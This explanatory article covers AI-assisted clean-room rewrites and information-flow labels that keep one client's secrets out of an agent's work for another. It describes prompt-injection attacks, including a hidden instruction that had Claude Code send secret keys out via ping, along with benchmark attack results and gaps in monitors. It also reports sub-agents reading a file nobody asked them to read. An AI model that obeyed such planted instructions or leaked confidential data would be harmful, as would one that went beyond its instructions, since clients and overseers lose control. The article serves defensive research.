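- **February 27:** Sub-agents used a GitHub tool to read an old file of about 567 lines, `universaldetector.py`, in full. Blanchard had not asked them to.

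Moving the folder had dealt with the copy on disk, but the same code was also on GitHub. Blanchard's best answer to the last incident is that he had committed the whole detection engine two days earlier, so that file can't have shaped it. That defence doesn't cover the compatibility code that Claude wrote afterwards. The things the sub-agents took from the file included a confidence threshold of 0.20. This hardly matters for chardet, because copyright doesn't protect a bare number, but it matters for A, whose secret is also a threshold in a file.

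### What the similarity scores are worth

JPlag measured an average similarity of only 3.30% between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, but Blanchard accepts that 6.0.0 was a derivative work and still under the LGPL. The average was low because he had added so much new material. The maximum stayed at 80.05% because the old detection code was still there. For 7.0.0, the average is 0.04% and the maximum is 1.30%, and the three matches behind these figures are import statements, routine command-line code and a false positive.

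So Claude didn't copy the text on any scale. But Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low, and most people would still call it derived from the original.

Blanchard's comparison of the designs is a better answer to this than JPlag's results, because a translation would have kept the old structure. The old versions ran dozens of detectors side by side and picked the result with the highest confidence score. Version 7.0.0 passes the text through 12 stages, each of which either gives an answer or narrows the list of candidates. He also found similar techniques in detectors that Google and a Firefox developer had written without using chardet's code. Like Davidian's microcode, these detectors suggest that the problem itself leads programmers to certain solutions.

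Still, the old chardet clearly influenced the new one. Blanchard wrote the requirements after more than a decade of working on chardet, and he told Claude to match the old version's classification of encodings. By the counterfactual definition, 7.0.0 derives from the earlier versions. Blanchard can accept that and still make his legal argument, which requires only that the new code contain nothing from the old code that copyright protects.

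### How lawyers and developers judged it

The lawyers who commented mostly looked at the resulting code. In a Fedora Linux discussion that Beasley (2026) started, Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, said he wasn't persuaded that 7.0.0 was a copy or derivative work. He had more doubts about the MIT licence, since code written almost entirely by AI may have no copyright to license. Blanchard then switched to 0BSD, which doesn't require attribution.

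In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker, an open-source lawyer, thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright. She also suggests that an AI can act as a "neutral actor" between the people who write the specification and those who implement it. That is hard to accept when the AI learned the old code in training. Weinberg (2026) opposes extending copyright to save open-source licences, because the first person to write code for a function could then control everyone else's version of it.

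Blanchard also cites Chan-jo Jun and Bruce Perens. Jun, a German lawyer, would ask whether the program's architecture, rather than its wording, survived. Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source, advised against rejecting AI-made programs over legal risk if someone has verified that they have little in common with other works.

Two Linux kernel developers were more worried about the process. Bottomley (2026) argued that once you have seen the original, you have to prove that anything similar you write contains none of it. He doubted that language models could provide this proof without essentially recreating a clean room. Tso (2026) imagined one model instance writing a specification and a second instance, trained on the same original, implementing it. If the result looked too similar, someone could ask for another rewrite to disguise it. A low JPlag score couldn't rule out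 this kind of disguise, which is a good reason to keep the transcripts.

Ronacher (2026), in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, regards a program written from scratch as a new work, though he admits he is biased because he had wanted chardet moved off the LGPL for years. He expects few such disputes to reach court, since everyone involved would be afraid of setting a precedent.

As Reed Smith notes, a rewrite that avoids copyright liability is no defence to a trade secret claim. If chardet had been secret, Blanchard would have been in much the same position as Hytera, whose engineers knew from Motorola's work which problems they needed to solve.

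### Developments since March

In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by anonymous programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from GitHub. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the court's refusal to broaden a narrow provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. But the programmers hadn't given proper notice that they wanted to argue about AI inputs, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The decision therefore does little to settle whether training counts as access.

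The method has spread to commercial software. In October, Brandon Thomas released early versions of replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, which he built with Claude Opus 5.5. He described them as clean-room work based on public specifications and watching how Adobe's programs behave. Guadamuz (2026) cautions in *Recreating Adobe* that nobody yet knows whether that process would withstand scrutiny. In November, Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* was still predicting lawsuits over such clones.

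Some open-source developers are changing their licences without waiting for the courts. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's computers, is moving its code from the MIT licence to the stricter GPL after seeing people use language models to get around licences.

### When the model already knows the original

Separate sessions don't remove what the model learned in training. Blanchard asked Claude to describe chardet from memory, without web access. Claude reproduced much of the architecture, including how the detectors check whether a byte sequence is valid, but its recall of the code was unreliable. It left out several detectors, got a formula wrong and made up names for states that are only numbers in the source code.

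Models can reproduce famous texts more exactly. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) recounts how a developer got GitHub Copilot to reproduce a well-known function from the game Quake, including its comments, in 2021. Tso cites researchers who extracted 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A developer whose model was trained on the original can no longer argue that they had no access to it. The developer still has other defences, such as arguing that any copied material is an idea rather than expression, as farnz (2025) points out in *How to check copyright?*, a reader's comment on a Linux news site. Asking the model is no substitute for checking the code. When Guadamuz asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities, the answer included a warning that it can't always tell when its code resembles code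 from its training.

A's notes are a much easier case. If nobody has published them or trained a model on them, the model can't have learned 43°C from them. The firm can often prove this with dates, since a model that finished training in March can't have been trained on notes that A wrote in June. The firm should record the exact model version, because a provider may update a model without changing its name.

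The argument from dates fails if the notes are older than the model and might have leaked. Asahi Linux bans AI-written contributions partly because models may have learned confidential Apple material. It gives no example of this, but it has reason to be careful because the project depends on its contributors never having seen Apple's documents. A's own staff could also have pasted the notes into a chatbot whose provider trains on conversations.

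The firm would be in a far worse position if it fine-tuned its agent's model (trained it further) on past projects, including A's. What the model learned from the notes would be in its weights, so every new session would start with that knowledge, even if the firm had carefully cleared the files and memory. Training on transcripts of the agent's work for A, or on the designs it produced, could have the same effect.

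Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small, separate set of weights called an adapter. The firm could train one adapter for each client and load only B's when it works for B. If it has trained a single model on every client's data, reverting to a version from before A's notes arrived is safest.

### Pairing an exposed model with a cleaner one

For public code, a company could look for a model that wasn't trained on the original code. Such models tend to be weak, so Hanmongkolchai tried having a strong model instruct them. The paper's title calls a clean room a "Chinese Wall." Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data Google doesn't disclose, read each programming task and added instructions to the code as comments. A weaker model then made the changes. It saw the task and the annotated code, but none of Gemini's other output.

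The test consisted of 105 Python editing problems, with 20 attempts at each. With detailed task descriptions, the share of attempts that passed all the tests was:

| Model making the changes | Alone | With Gemini's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 9.1% | 21.2% |
| StarCoder2 Instruct | 35.1% | 42.1% |
| Phi-4 | 54.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% | not tested |

The comments helped all three weaker models, and Phi-4 did better with them than Gemini did by itself. But Microsoft hasn't disclosed Phi-4's training data, and StarCoder2's includes code with no stated licence. Comma, the only one trained entirely on openly licensed material, still failed almost four attempts in five. All three are small models from 2024 or 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

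The experiment measured how well the models could program, not how well the wall worked. Nobody reviewed Gemini's comments before the weaker model read them, so Gemini could have passed on something it had memorised. Hanmongkolchai doesn't claim that the technique would meet the legal requirements for a clean room.

The main advantage of a model like Comma is that its training data is public. A company can search the data for the program it wants to replace. If a thorough search finds nothing, that is much better evidence that the model wasn't trained on the program than the model's failure to recite the code.

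An open licence alone proves much less. It lets people use the code, usually with attribution, but a model trained on that code has still seen it. The developers of Comma's dataset also warn that people often republish copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. Even a correctly labelled project may include code under a different licence. Pip, Python's standard package installer, is under the MIT licence but for years included a copy of chardet, which was under the LGPL, so a filter that checked only each project's main licence would have let chardet in. And a dataset without the code may still contain articles that explain how it works.

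The firm would gain little from using Comma for B's charger. A's notes aren't in any public dataset, so a stronger model that finished training before A wrote them is just as clean. Either model would be exposed to the notes as soon as someone put them in its context.

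## Tracking confidential data through an agent with labels

Information-flow control lets the agent read secrets but uses labels to restrict where its work may go. Before the agent sends anything, the system checks whether its label allows that destination. The check doesn't depend on the output's wording, so it treats a copied value of 43°C, a number changed from 46 to 44 and a missing fast-charging mode the same way.

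### From two levels to lists of readers

The simplest scheme has two labels, L for public data and H for secret data. Information may flow from L to H but not back, which computer scientists write as L ⊑ H. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both:

L ⊔ L = L
L ⊔ H = H
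H ⊔ H = H

A set of labels with an order and joins of this kind is called a lattice. *SPA* (2026) gives the classical rule that a value may move only where the order of the labels allows. The same mathematics works for integrity, which is how far the data can be trusted. If an agent combines trusted and untrusted text, the result is untrusted. Most systems for agents track confidentiality and integrity as a pair.

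Two levels of confidentiality aren't enough for the engineering firm. A's notes and B's files are both labeled secret, so the firm can't block the notes from going to B without also blocking B's own files.

A better label for the firm is a list of the people who may read the data. Someone may read a combined document only if they may read every part of it, so the join of two lists is their intersection. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example with four people called A, B, C and D:

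{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A shorter list is more restrictive, and a public document has everyone on its list. In the 43°C case, the labels work out like this:

| What the agent has read | Who may read what it writes |
|---|---|
| B's files | Client B, the firm |
| B's files and a public datasheet | Client B, the firm |
| B's files, the datasheet and A's notes | The firm |

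With A's notes in the context, the firm can't send the design to B, the client who paid for it. The label records only that the agent was exposed to the notes, so the rule protects A at B's expense even if the agent ignored them and took 43°C from the datasheet.

Microsoft applies the same rule to Alex's mailbox. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email about the sales figures, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may read a reply that the agent writes after reading both emails, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could have sent the reply without asking.

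### Why one document restricts everything that follows

Taint tracking passes the labels of inputs on to everything computed from them. It can be quite precise in an ordinary program. If a line of code adds two numbers, the sum gets only the labels of those two numbers.

It can't be that precise with a language model, which mixes everything in its context, so the safe rule is to give every response the join of all the labels there. Here is how that might go for the firm's agent:

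| Step | Who may read what the agent writes next |
|---|---|
| The agent reads B's requirements | Client B, the firm |
| It emails B a question about the charger's case | Client B, the firm |
| It reads A's notes | The firm |
| It drafts an email to B about the delivery date | The firm |

The first email goes through because the agent wrote it before reading the notes. The check blocks the email about the delivery date, even though that email has nothing to do with batteries. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that once a recipient has dropped off the list, the agent can't unblock a message to them by reading more documents, even public ones, because an intersection can never add a reader. The firm's easiest fix is to start a new session that hasn't read the notes.

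The check must also account for what a tool is about to read. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single step. A monitor that checked only the agent's current label would allow the call and detect the problem only after the email was sent. Their system instead computes the label the call would produce and checks that.

### How FIDES keeps the context usable

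Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a system called FIDES to stop one restricted document from blocking the rest of the job. It hides restricted data from the main model until the model needs it. Suppose that the agent is designing B's charger, and a search of the firm's files returns A's notes:

1. The search tool returns its results with labels. Each field can have its own, so the date of an email can be public while the body isn't.
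2. The planner, which is the software that manages the conversation with the model, compares each label with the label of the context. If adding a field would restrict the context further, the planner stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can use the variable without reading it. For example, it can ask a tool to move the notes to A's folder, and the planner fills in the contents and their label when it runs the tool.
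4. If the model needs to know something about the notes, it can put a question to an isolated model. This second model has no tools and sees only the question and the chosen variables. Its answer goes into a new variable, which gets the join of the labels of the context and those variables.
5. The main model can require the answer to have a certain type, such as yes or no, one item from a list, or free text. Software can then prevent the isolated model from writing anything else. The type becomes part of the answer's label.
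6. The main model can also choose to read a variable. The label of the context then becomes the join of its old label and the variable's.
7. Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool. If the call breaks the policy, the engine blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

If the main model never reads A's notes or any answer based on them, it can write the design and the firm can send it to B. The firm could also use the log to show that the notes stayed in a variable. This is much like a clean room, except that the secret is on the same computer as the designer, and software rather than a separate team keeps them apart.

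Whether the agent can leak a secret depends on the policy applied in the last step. Costa and colleagues describe one rule that allows an important action only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and another that lets the agent send data only to people on the data's reader list. A follow-up paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), lets a tool send data if the action satisfies *either* rule. An agent with only trusted material in its context can therefore send a secret to someone who isn't on the list, on the assumption that the user intended this. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel works the same way.

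That is reasonable if the main worry is an attacker who tricks the agent, but it doesn't protect client A. If the firm treats both clients' files as trusted, the agent could read A's notes, write B's design and send it to B without breaking the policy, so the firm needs the reader check every time.

### What a typed answer can leak

A yes-or-no answer about A's notes reveals much less than a summary of them, so a FIDES policy can let the agent use the short answer where it would block the summary. The most that an answer can reveal depends on how many different answers are possible:

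- yes or no: log₂ 2 = 1 bit
- one of k options: log₂ k bits
- twenty yes-or-no answers: 20 bits, or up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 distinguishable results

These limits hold however long the confidential document is. *L3M* (2026) describes another system for running agents. Its similar limit relies on the fact that an agent can't pass on more information about a secret than it took in. The system counts the bytes the agent has read under each label. If the agent reads 64 bytes of private data and then sends two 50-byte messages, it has leaked at most 64 bytes of that data, not 100.

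Limits like this are useful when the secret is large. Twenty yes-or-no answers can't convey a million lines of source code, but four are enough to identify A's threshold among 11 plausible values (log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits), as four approvals or rejections would be in a clean room. Even one bit can be valuable, since learning whether the cheaper sensor failed A's tests could save B weeks of work.

Costa and colleagues correctly argue that a yes or no is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions, so restricting an agent to small answers is a good defence against its being tricked. It is a poor defence against leaking a small secret, because a yes or no can be enough to reveal one.

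Labels also don't track how much information the agent gathers over several answers. In any lattice, joining a label with itself gives the same label. If the agent reads twenty yes-or-no answers, their combined type is still "yes or no", although together they can distinguish more than a million cases. A firm that relies on typed answers therefore needs to count separately how many the agent has read about each secret, and it should set a lower limit for smaller secrets.

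Restricting the form of an answer doesn't make it true. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a manipulated sub-agent can still pick a false answer from the permitted list.

### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Noninterference, the strongest guarantee in this field, means that changing the secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, defines it by comparing two runs of the same program that start with the same public data but may have different secrets. The program satisfies noninterference if, whenever both runs finish, they produce the same visible output.

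FIDES doesn't guarantee this. A short program shows what can get past it, where h is secret and l is public:

if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2
output l

Anyone who sees a 1 in l knows that h is 0. Taint tracking still leaves l public, because the program sets it to 1 or 2, neither of which is secret, and never copies h into it. This is an implicit flow, because h affects l only by determining which assignment runs. Setting l to h + 1 would have been an explicit flow, which taint tracking would have caught.

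What FIDES guarantees is explicit secrecy. To test for it, take the steps that one run actually performed, ignore the decisions that led to them, and repeat those steps with a different secret. Let g be the combined effect of the steps on the stored data, and write d₁ =_L d₂ if two sets of data have the same public part. The requirement is:

for every d₁ and d₂, if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

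When h is 0, the program above sets l to 1 and outputs l. Repeating those two steps gives 1 whatever h is, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy even though it leaks whether h is 0.

A program can satisfy noninterference and still fail explicit secrecy, so explicit secrecy isn't simply a weaker version of noninterference. Schoepe and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs the secret h if h is 0 and otherwise outputs 0. It always prints 0, so it reveals nothing and satisfies noninterference. It fails explicit secrecy because one of its possible steps is to output h, and that step on its own would print 5 if h were 5.

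For an agent, labels miss leaks mostly when it chooses between actions. Anything the model writes after reading A's notes gets the notes' label, whether or not they influenced it. But suppose the agent has stored public datasheets for two sensors in variables, because they came from the web and might contain malicious instructions. It then reads A's notes in full, learns that the cheaper sensor failed, and sends B the datasheet for the expensive one. The reader check allows this because anyone may read that datasheet, even though A's notes determined which one the agent sent.

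The datasheet contains none of A's information, and the run satisfies explicit secrecy. But without A's notes the agent might have sent the other datasheet, so its choice derives from them under the counterfactual definition. Noninterference would rule out that dependence. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees which tools an agent calls may be able to infer something about the secret.

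They settled for explicit secrecy because noninterference would essentially forbid the agent from writing anywhere public after reading anything secret, which would make most office assistants useless. The firm could accept that restriction on B's project, though, because the agent has no legitimate need for A's notes there. The firm could block every call that reaches B once the notes enter the context.

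The proof also leaves out timing and network packet size, either of which can reveal information. It treats the model as deterministic, although real models usually sample their words. The natural guarantee for sampled output is probabilistic noninterference, which compares the probabilities of outputs.

Cai and colleagues also ran a FIDES-style tracker on the benchmark they had built for their own system. Its F1 score, which combines how many flows a system finds with how many of its alarms are correct, was 0.522, compared with 0.928 for theirs. It missed cases in which a web page changed which tool the agent called, as one would expect from the definition. It also raised an alarm whenever an untrusted page fed into a report, even if the agent used nothing harmful from it. Cai and colleagues count that as a weakness, which is a little unfair because a system that labels exposure is supposed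 to raise those alarms.

### What the AgentDojo tests showed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It also has 36 tasks that an attacker tries to make the agent carry out by prompt injection (planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email).

With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding untrusted data in variables cut this to 21. With the checks switched on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The checks also stopped some legitimate work, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

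| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent with the same kind of checks. With o1, a reasoning model, the advantage grew to 16 points because o1 was better at working with variables. FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks with GPT-4o, because the policies allowed many of those tasks anyway and the variables only made them harder to complete.

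Kolluri and colleagues later made the agent aware of its labels and policies so that it could plan around them. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every important action. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and the restrictions would probably reduce task completion less with current ones.

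Client A can't conclude much from these results. AgentDojo mainly measures whether an attacker can hijack an agent, and no attacker is involved when the firm's agent reads A's notes and uses them for B. In their 2025 tests, Costa and colleagues hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. They also left out the software that enforces typed answers, since most of the tasks didn't need it. So the tests didn't cover the features that would protect A's notes.

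The paper didn't count an attack as successful if it changed the text the agent wrote but didn't change the agent's actions or breach confidentiality. That makes sense in a study of hijacking, but if A's notes turn a 46 into a 44 in the text, A would be complaining about exactly that kind of change.

### CaMeL and other designs

The best-known alternative is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts what the program needs from documents. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed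 a comparable share of the tasks.

The main difference, according to Kolluri and colleagues, is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. A FIDES agent can look at a result and change its plan, but its context then becomes more restricted. CaMeL is therefore the safer choice for the firm, because a planner that never sees A's notes can't be influenced by them when it picks a datasheet. But CaMeL doesn't work for a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list", where the right steps depend on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues counted only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as this kind, but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks.

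Programming languages can enforce similar rules. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes its actions as Haskell programs. Before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it doesn't fit the policy. One intended policy addresses the firm's own problem of keeping one customer's data from reaching another. The agent completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL did.

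*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the main model never receives classified text. If the agent prints a classified value, it gets a placeholder, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel. A trusted model can process the text, but its answers stay classified.

### What labels take for granted

All these systems depend on someone labelling the data correctly when it enters. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), warns that the system treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. But Microsoft's documentation gives a stricter default, untrusted and public, and describes it as secure.

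Both defaults make unlabelled data public. Treating unknown data as untrusted is a sensible precaution against prompt injection, but it doesn't protect confidentiality. If a developer at the firm forgot to label the tool that fetches A's notes, the agent could send those notes to anyone. The firm can and should change the default to private.

Even correct labels wouldn't be enough in this version. It has three levels of confidentiality instead of reader lists, so it can't distinguish A's private files from B's. It also hides only untrusted data automatically, so private notes from a trusted source go straight into the main model's context. In June, Microsoft described a separate prototype that can pass reader lists between tools, which is closer to what the firm needs.

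A label can also be wrong or get lost. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to determine who could read it, but someone may have shared it more widely since. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory and uses it in a report three days later. By then, the FIDES-style tracker had lost the forecast's label, which it kept only for the first session. A "lessons learned" note based on A's tests would lose its label the same way unless the firm stored the label with the note.

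The check must also cover every way data can leave the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code in which a hidden instruction told the agent to read secret keys and send them out with `ping`, a command that tests network connections. Claude Code asked for approval before running many other commands that could send data, but not before running `ping`. Labels would not have stopped this attack if the label check had also skipped `ping`.

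Labels don't protect secrets that arrive by a route the system treats as public. Costa and colleagues give the user's messages the least restrictive label by default. If an engineer who has read A's notes types "cut the current at 43°C" into the prompt, the system labels the number as trusted and public. They also assume that the model is public. If the firm has fine-tuned its model on A's notes, B's design could derive from those notes even if every label in the system is correct.

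## Making labels less restrictive and guarantees stronger

If every document an agent reads restricts everything it writes afterwards, an agent that reads widely soon can't send anything. Security researchers call this label creep, and it stops a lot of legitimate work. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL, the system whose planner never sees what its tools return, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on.

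### Dropping the labels of documents that didn't matter

A model rarely needs everything in its context. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use this to remove labels that an answer doesn't need. At the firm, their method would work like this:

1. The agent writes a design with B's requirements, the datasheet and A's notes in its context.
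2. The system picks a less restrictive label, such as "client B and the firm", and keeps only the documents that this label allows. That leaves the requirements and the datasheet.
3. It calculates how probable the same design would be with only those documents in the context.
4. If the design is still nearly as probable, the system accepts the new label and tries even less restrictive ones.
5. The model writes a new design from the remaining documents. The system releases this one and discards the first.

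The test in step 3 uses perplexity, which is 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability of the design's tokens. The new label passes if

perplexity without the notes − perplexity with the notes ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the operator sets. If the average probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the perplexity rises from 1.25 to about 1.43. That would just pass with a λ of 0.2, the value that Siddiqui and colleagues used in one of their tests.

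Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it may barely change even when the notes strongly affect the one number A cares about. Suppose the design is 1,000 tokens long and the notes matter only for the "43", whose probability falls from 60% to 20% without them. The perplexity rises by about 0.1%, so the search classifies the notes as unnecessary.

The last step matters because the firm would be relying on a bad estimate if it sent B the first design. The second design can't contain anything from the notes, because the model wrote it without them. A mistake in the search may make the design worse, perhaps by changing 43 to 45, but it doesn't put A's information into the text. This holds even if a malicious document has misled the model, since software controls which documents the model gets. Rewriting also deals with the case in which 43 appears in both the notes and the datasheet, because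 the 43 in the second design can't have come from the notes.

In the hardest test, each question came with 14 documents, which can be combined in 16,384 ways. The search identified exactly the documents that mattered for 86% of the questions. When asked directly which documents had mattered, a small Llama 2 model was right 1.6% of the time and a large one 12.7%. In a test with agent conversations, there were 20 cases where the label could be relaxed. The search relaxed it in 17 of them with the small model and 19 with the large one.

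News articles were harder. The small model relaxed the label in 57% of the possible cases, but in 23% of the cases where it did, it had dropped an article the answer needed. The best value of λ also varied between tests, so the firm would have to tune it for its own documents.

### The choice of documents can leak too

The system guarantees that A's notes don't affect the text of the second design, but it read those notes to decide whether B could have a second design.

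Suppose B asks only for a charging threshold, and the datasheet says 43°C. If A's notes agree, the agent first answers 43°C. That answer is also probable without the notes, so B receives it. If the notes say 47°C and explain why the datasheet is wrong, the agent first answers 47°C, which is improbable without the notes, so the system keeps the restrictive label and B gets nothing. B can therefore infer whether A's tests agreed with the datasheet. This implicit flow can leak up to one bit per question, and B can ask more than one.

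The firm can avoid the leak by choosing the label before anyone opens the notes. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if an operator knows in advance who will read the result, the system can skip the search and retrieve only the documents that reader may see. An older technique, secure multi-execution, does the same for ordinary programs by running the program once for each security level and replacing any data above that level with dummy values.

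B's design will always go to B, so the firm has no reason to run the search. The search is more useful when nobody can predict who will read a result, such as an email that someone may forward.

### Screening the conversation first

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *RTBAS* that the search is too slow. They estimate that it needs 16 to 64 extra model calls with four to six levels of labels. That estimate is a worst case. If the labels are simply ranked from public to secret, the search needs at most one check per level.

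In their own system, a screener reads the conversation before each reply or tool call and picks out the parts the agent needs. Software blanks out the rest, and the agent's next step gets only the labels of what remains. If that step would still break the policy, the system asks the user to confirm it.

The screener can be either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores. These scores estimate how much harder an output word would be to predict if the model couldn't see a given input word. Zhong and colleagues calculated them with a tiny open model on logs from agents running on GPT-4o and Claude. Parts of the conversation that a tool call didn't depend on usually scored below 0.2, but so did 14% of the parts it did depend on in the GPT-4o logs and 44% in the Claude logs. A cut-off at 0.2 would therefore miss many dependencies, which is presumably why they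 trained a network to interpret the scores.

RTBAS stopped every targeted attack in the AgentDojo benchmark and completed only 2% fewer tasks under attack. In a separate test of accidental leaks, it protected confidential data as well as an ideal screener would. On all but one task, it also ran the same tool calls as the ideal screener without asking the user.

Blanking out the notes protects them for the same reason that rewriting the design does. But a screener that chooses individual passages can leak more than a system that only chooses a label. Suppose the conversation contains datasheets for two sensors, and A's notes show that the cheaper one failed. The screener might decide that the agent needs only the expensive sensor's datasheet and blank out the other datasheet and the notes. The agent would then recommend the expensive sensor to B, and the remaining labels would not include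 A.

### Measuring influence

Storek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure a document's influence instead of asking a model to judge it. GIF stands for Geometric Information Flow. It uses the model's Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. From this table, it calculates an upper limit on the mutual information between a passage S and an output Y:

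I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the passage, and H(S | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the output. A's threshold has 11 plausible values, so its uncertainty is about 3.5 bits. A design that narrows the threshold to two equally likely values reveals about 2.5 bits.

GIF found nearly all of the harmful flows in tests of prompt injection and privacy leaks. Combined with small language models that decided which flows were acceptable, it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 acting as a judge and used up to 81 times fewer tokens.

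Storek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that the limit is valid, but only for small changes around the text the model read. Removing A's notes is a larger change, and it could affect the design much more than the Jacobian suggests. Measurements on small models also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which would be useful to the firm because commercial providers rarely let customers see a model's internals. However, the proof applies only to the model whose Jacobian the firm calculates, not to the one that wrote the design.

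### Asking people less often

When a check blocks an action, the system can ask a person to approve it. But if it asks too often, people start approving requests without reading them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human operators among the weak points of any secure system, partly because they may not understand what a permission prompt would allow.

Kolluri and colleagues, whose 2026 planner knows the labels and policies it has to work with, count approvals as well as completed tasks. Their main measure is:

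TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without asking anyone for approval. With o4-mini and no limit on approval requests, the planner completed 73.2% of AgentDojo's tasks and needed about 19 approvals across the whole benchmark. FIDES completed 75.7% but needed about 37.

Part of the improvement comes from requiring the planner, before opening a hidden document, to explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains ten errands, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy instead of approving each errand.

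Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offer no such shortcut for secrets. Whether to release private information depends on who will receive it and why, so the user has to approve each release separately. This is sensible, because if an engineer at the firm could declare A's notes harmless once, the agent could then send them to anyone.

The approval counts assume that the user approves every request in a successful run, so they measure how often the agent interrupts the user but not the quality of the user's decisions.

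### Noninterference for a random model

FIDES allows a secret to influence which action an agent takes, as when A's notes determine which public datasheet the agent sends to B. Garby and colleagues prevent this in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. LLMbda labels every value and the conversation with the model, and the label of a decision also applies to whatever the program does because of that decision. If the agent chooses a datasheet after reading the notes, the choice gets the notes' label, and a check on outgoing messages can stop the agent from sending the datasheet.

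A program can also copy its conversation, read the notes only in the copy and then discard it. The notes never enter the main conversation, and any answer the program brings back keeps the notes' label.

The central theorem is a slightly weaker form of probabilistic noninterference, which would make everything B can see equally probable whatever the secret is. The theorem lets the secret affect whether a run finishes. Suppose these are the results with A's notes and with blank pages in their place:

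| What B receives | With A's notes | With blank pages |
|---|---|---|
| A design with 43°C | 50% | 40% |
| A design with 45°C | 30% | 40% |
| Nothing, because the run doesn't finish | 20% | 20% |

The theorem allows this because the larger of each design's two probabilities add up to 50% + 40% = 90%, which is no more than 100%. The difference between the runs could therefore be due entirely to which ones failed to finish. The theorem would not allow the agent to write 43 with a probability of 60% with the notes and 20% without them, and 45 the rest of the time, because the total would be 60% + 80% = 140%.

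If every run finishes, the theorem allows no difference at all. By the counterfactual definition, the design then doesn't derive from the notes. Otherwise, there is a limit on how far apart the results can be:

½ × (sum of the differences between the probabilities of each result) ≤ average probability of not finishing

In the table, the left side is 10% and the right side is 20%.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues imagine a version of the program that skips a step and returns an empty value as soon as its label rises above what B may see. This version behaves the same way whatever the notes contain. Skipping steps never makes a visible result less likely, so the probabilities in the skipping version are upper limits for both real runs. The argument, which the Lean proof checker has verified, covers every program in the language, including code the model writes while the agent is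 running.

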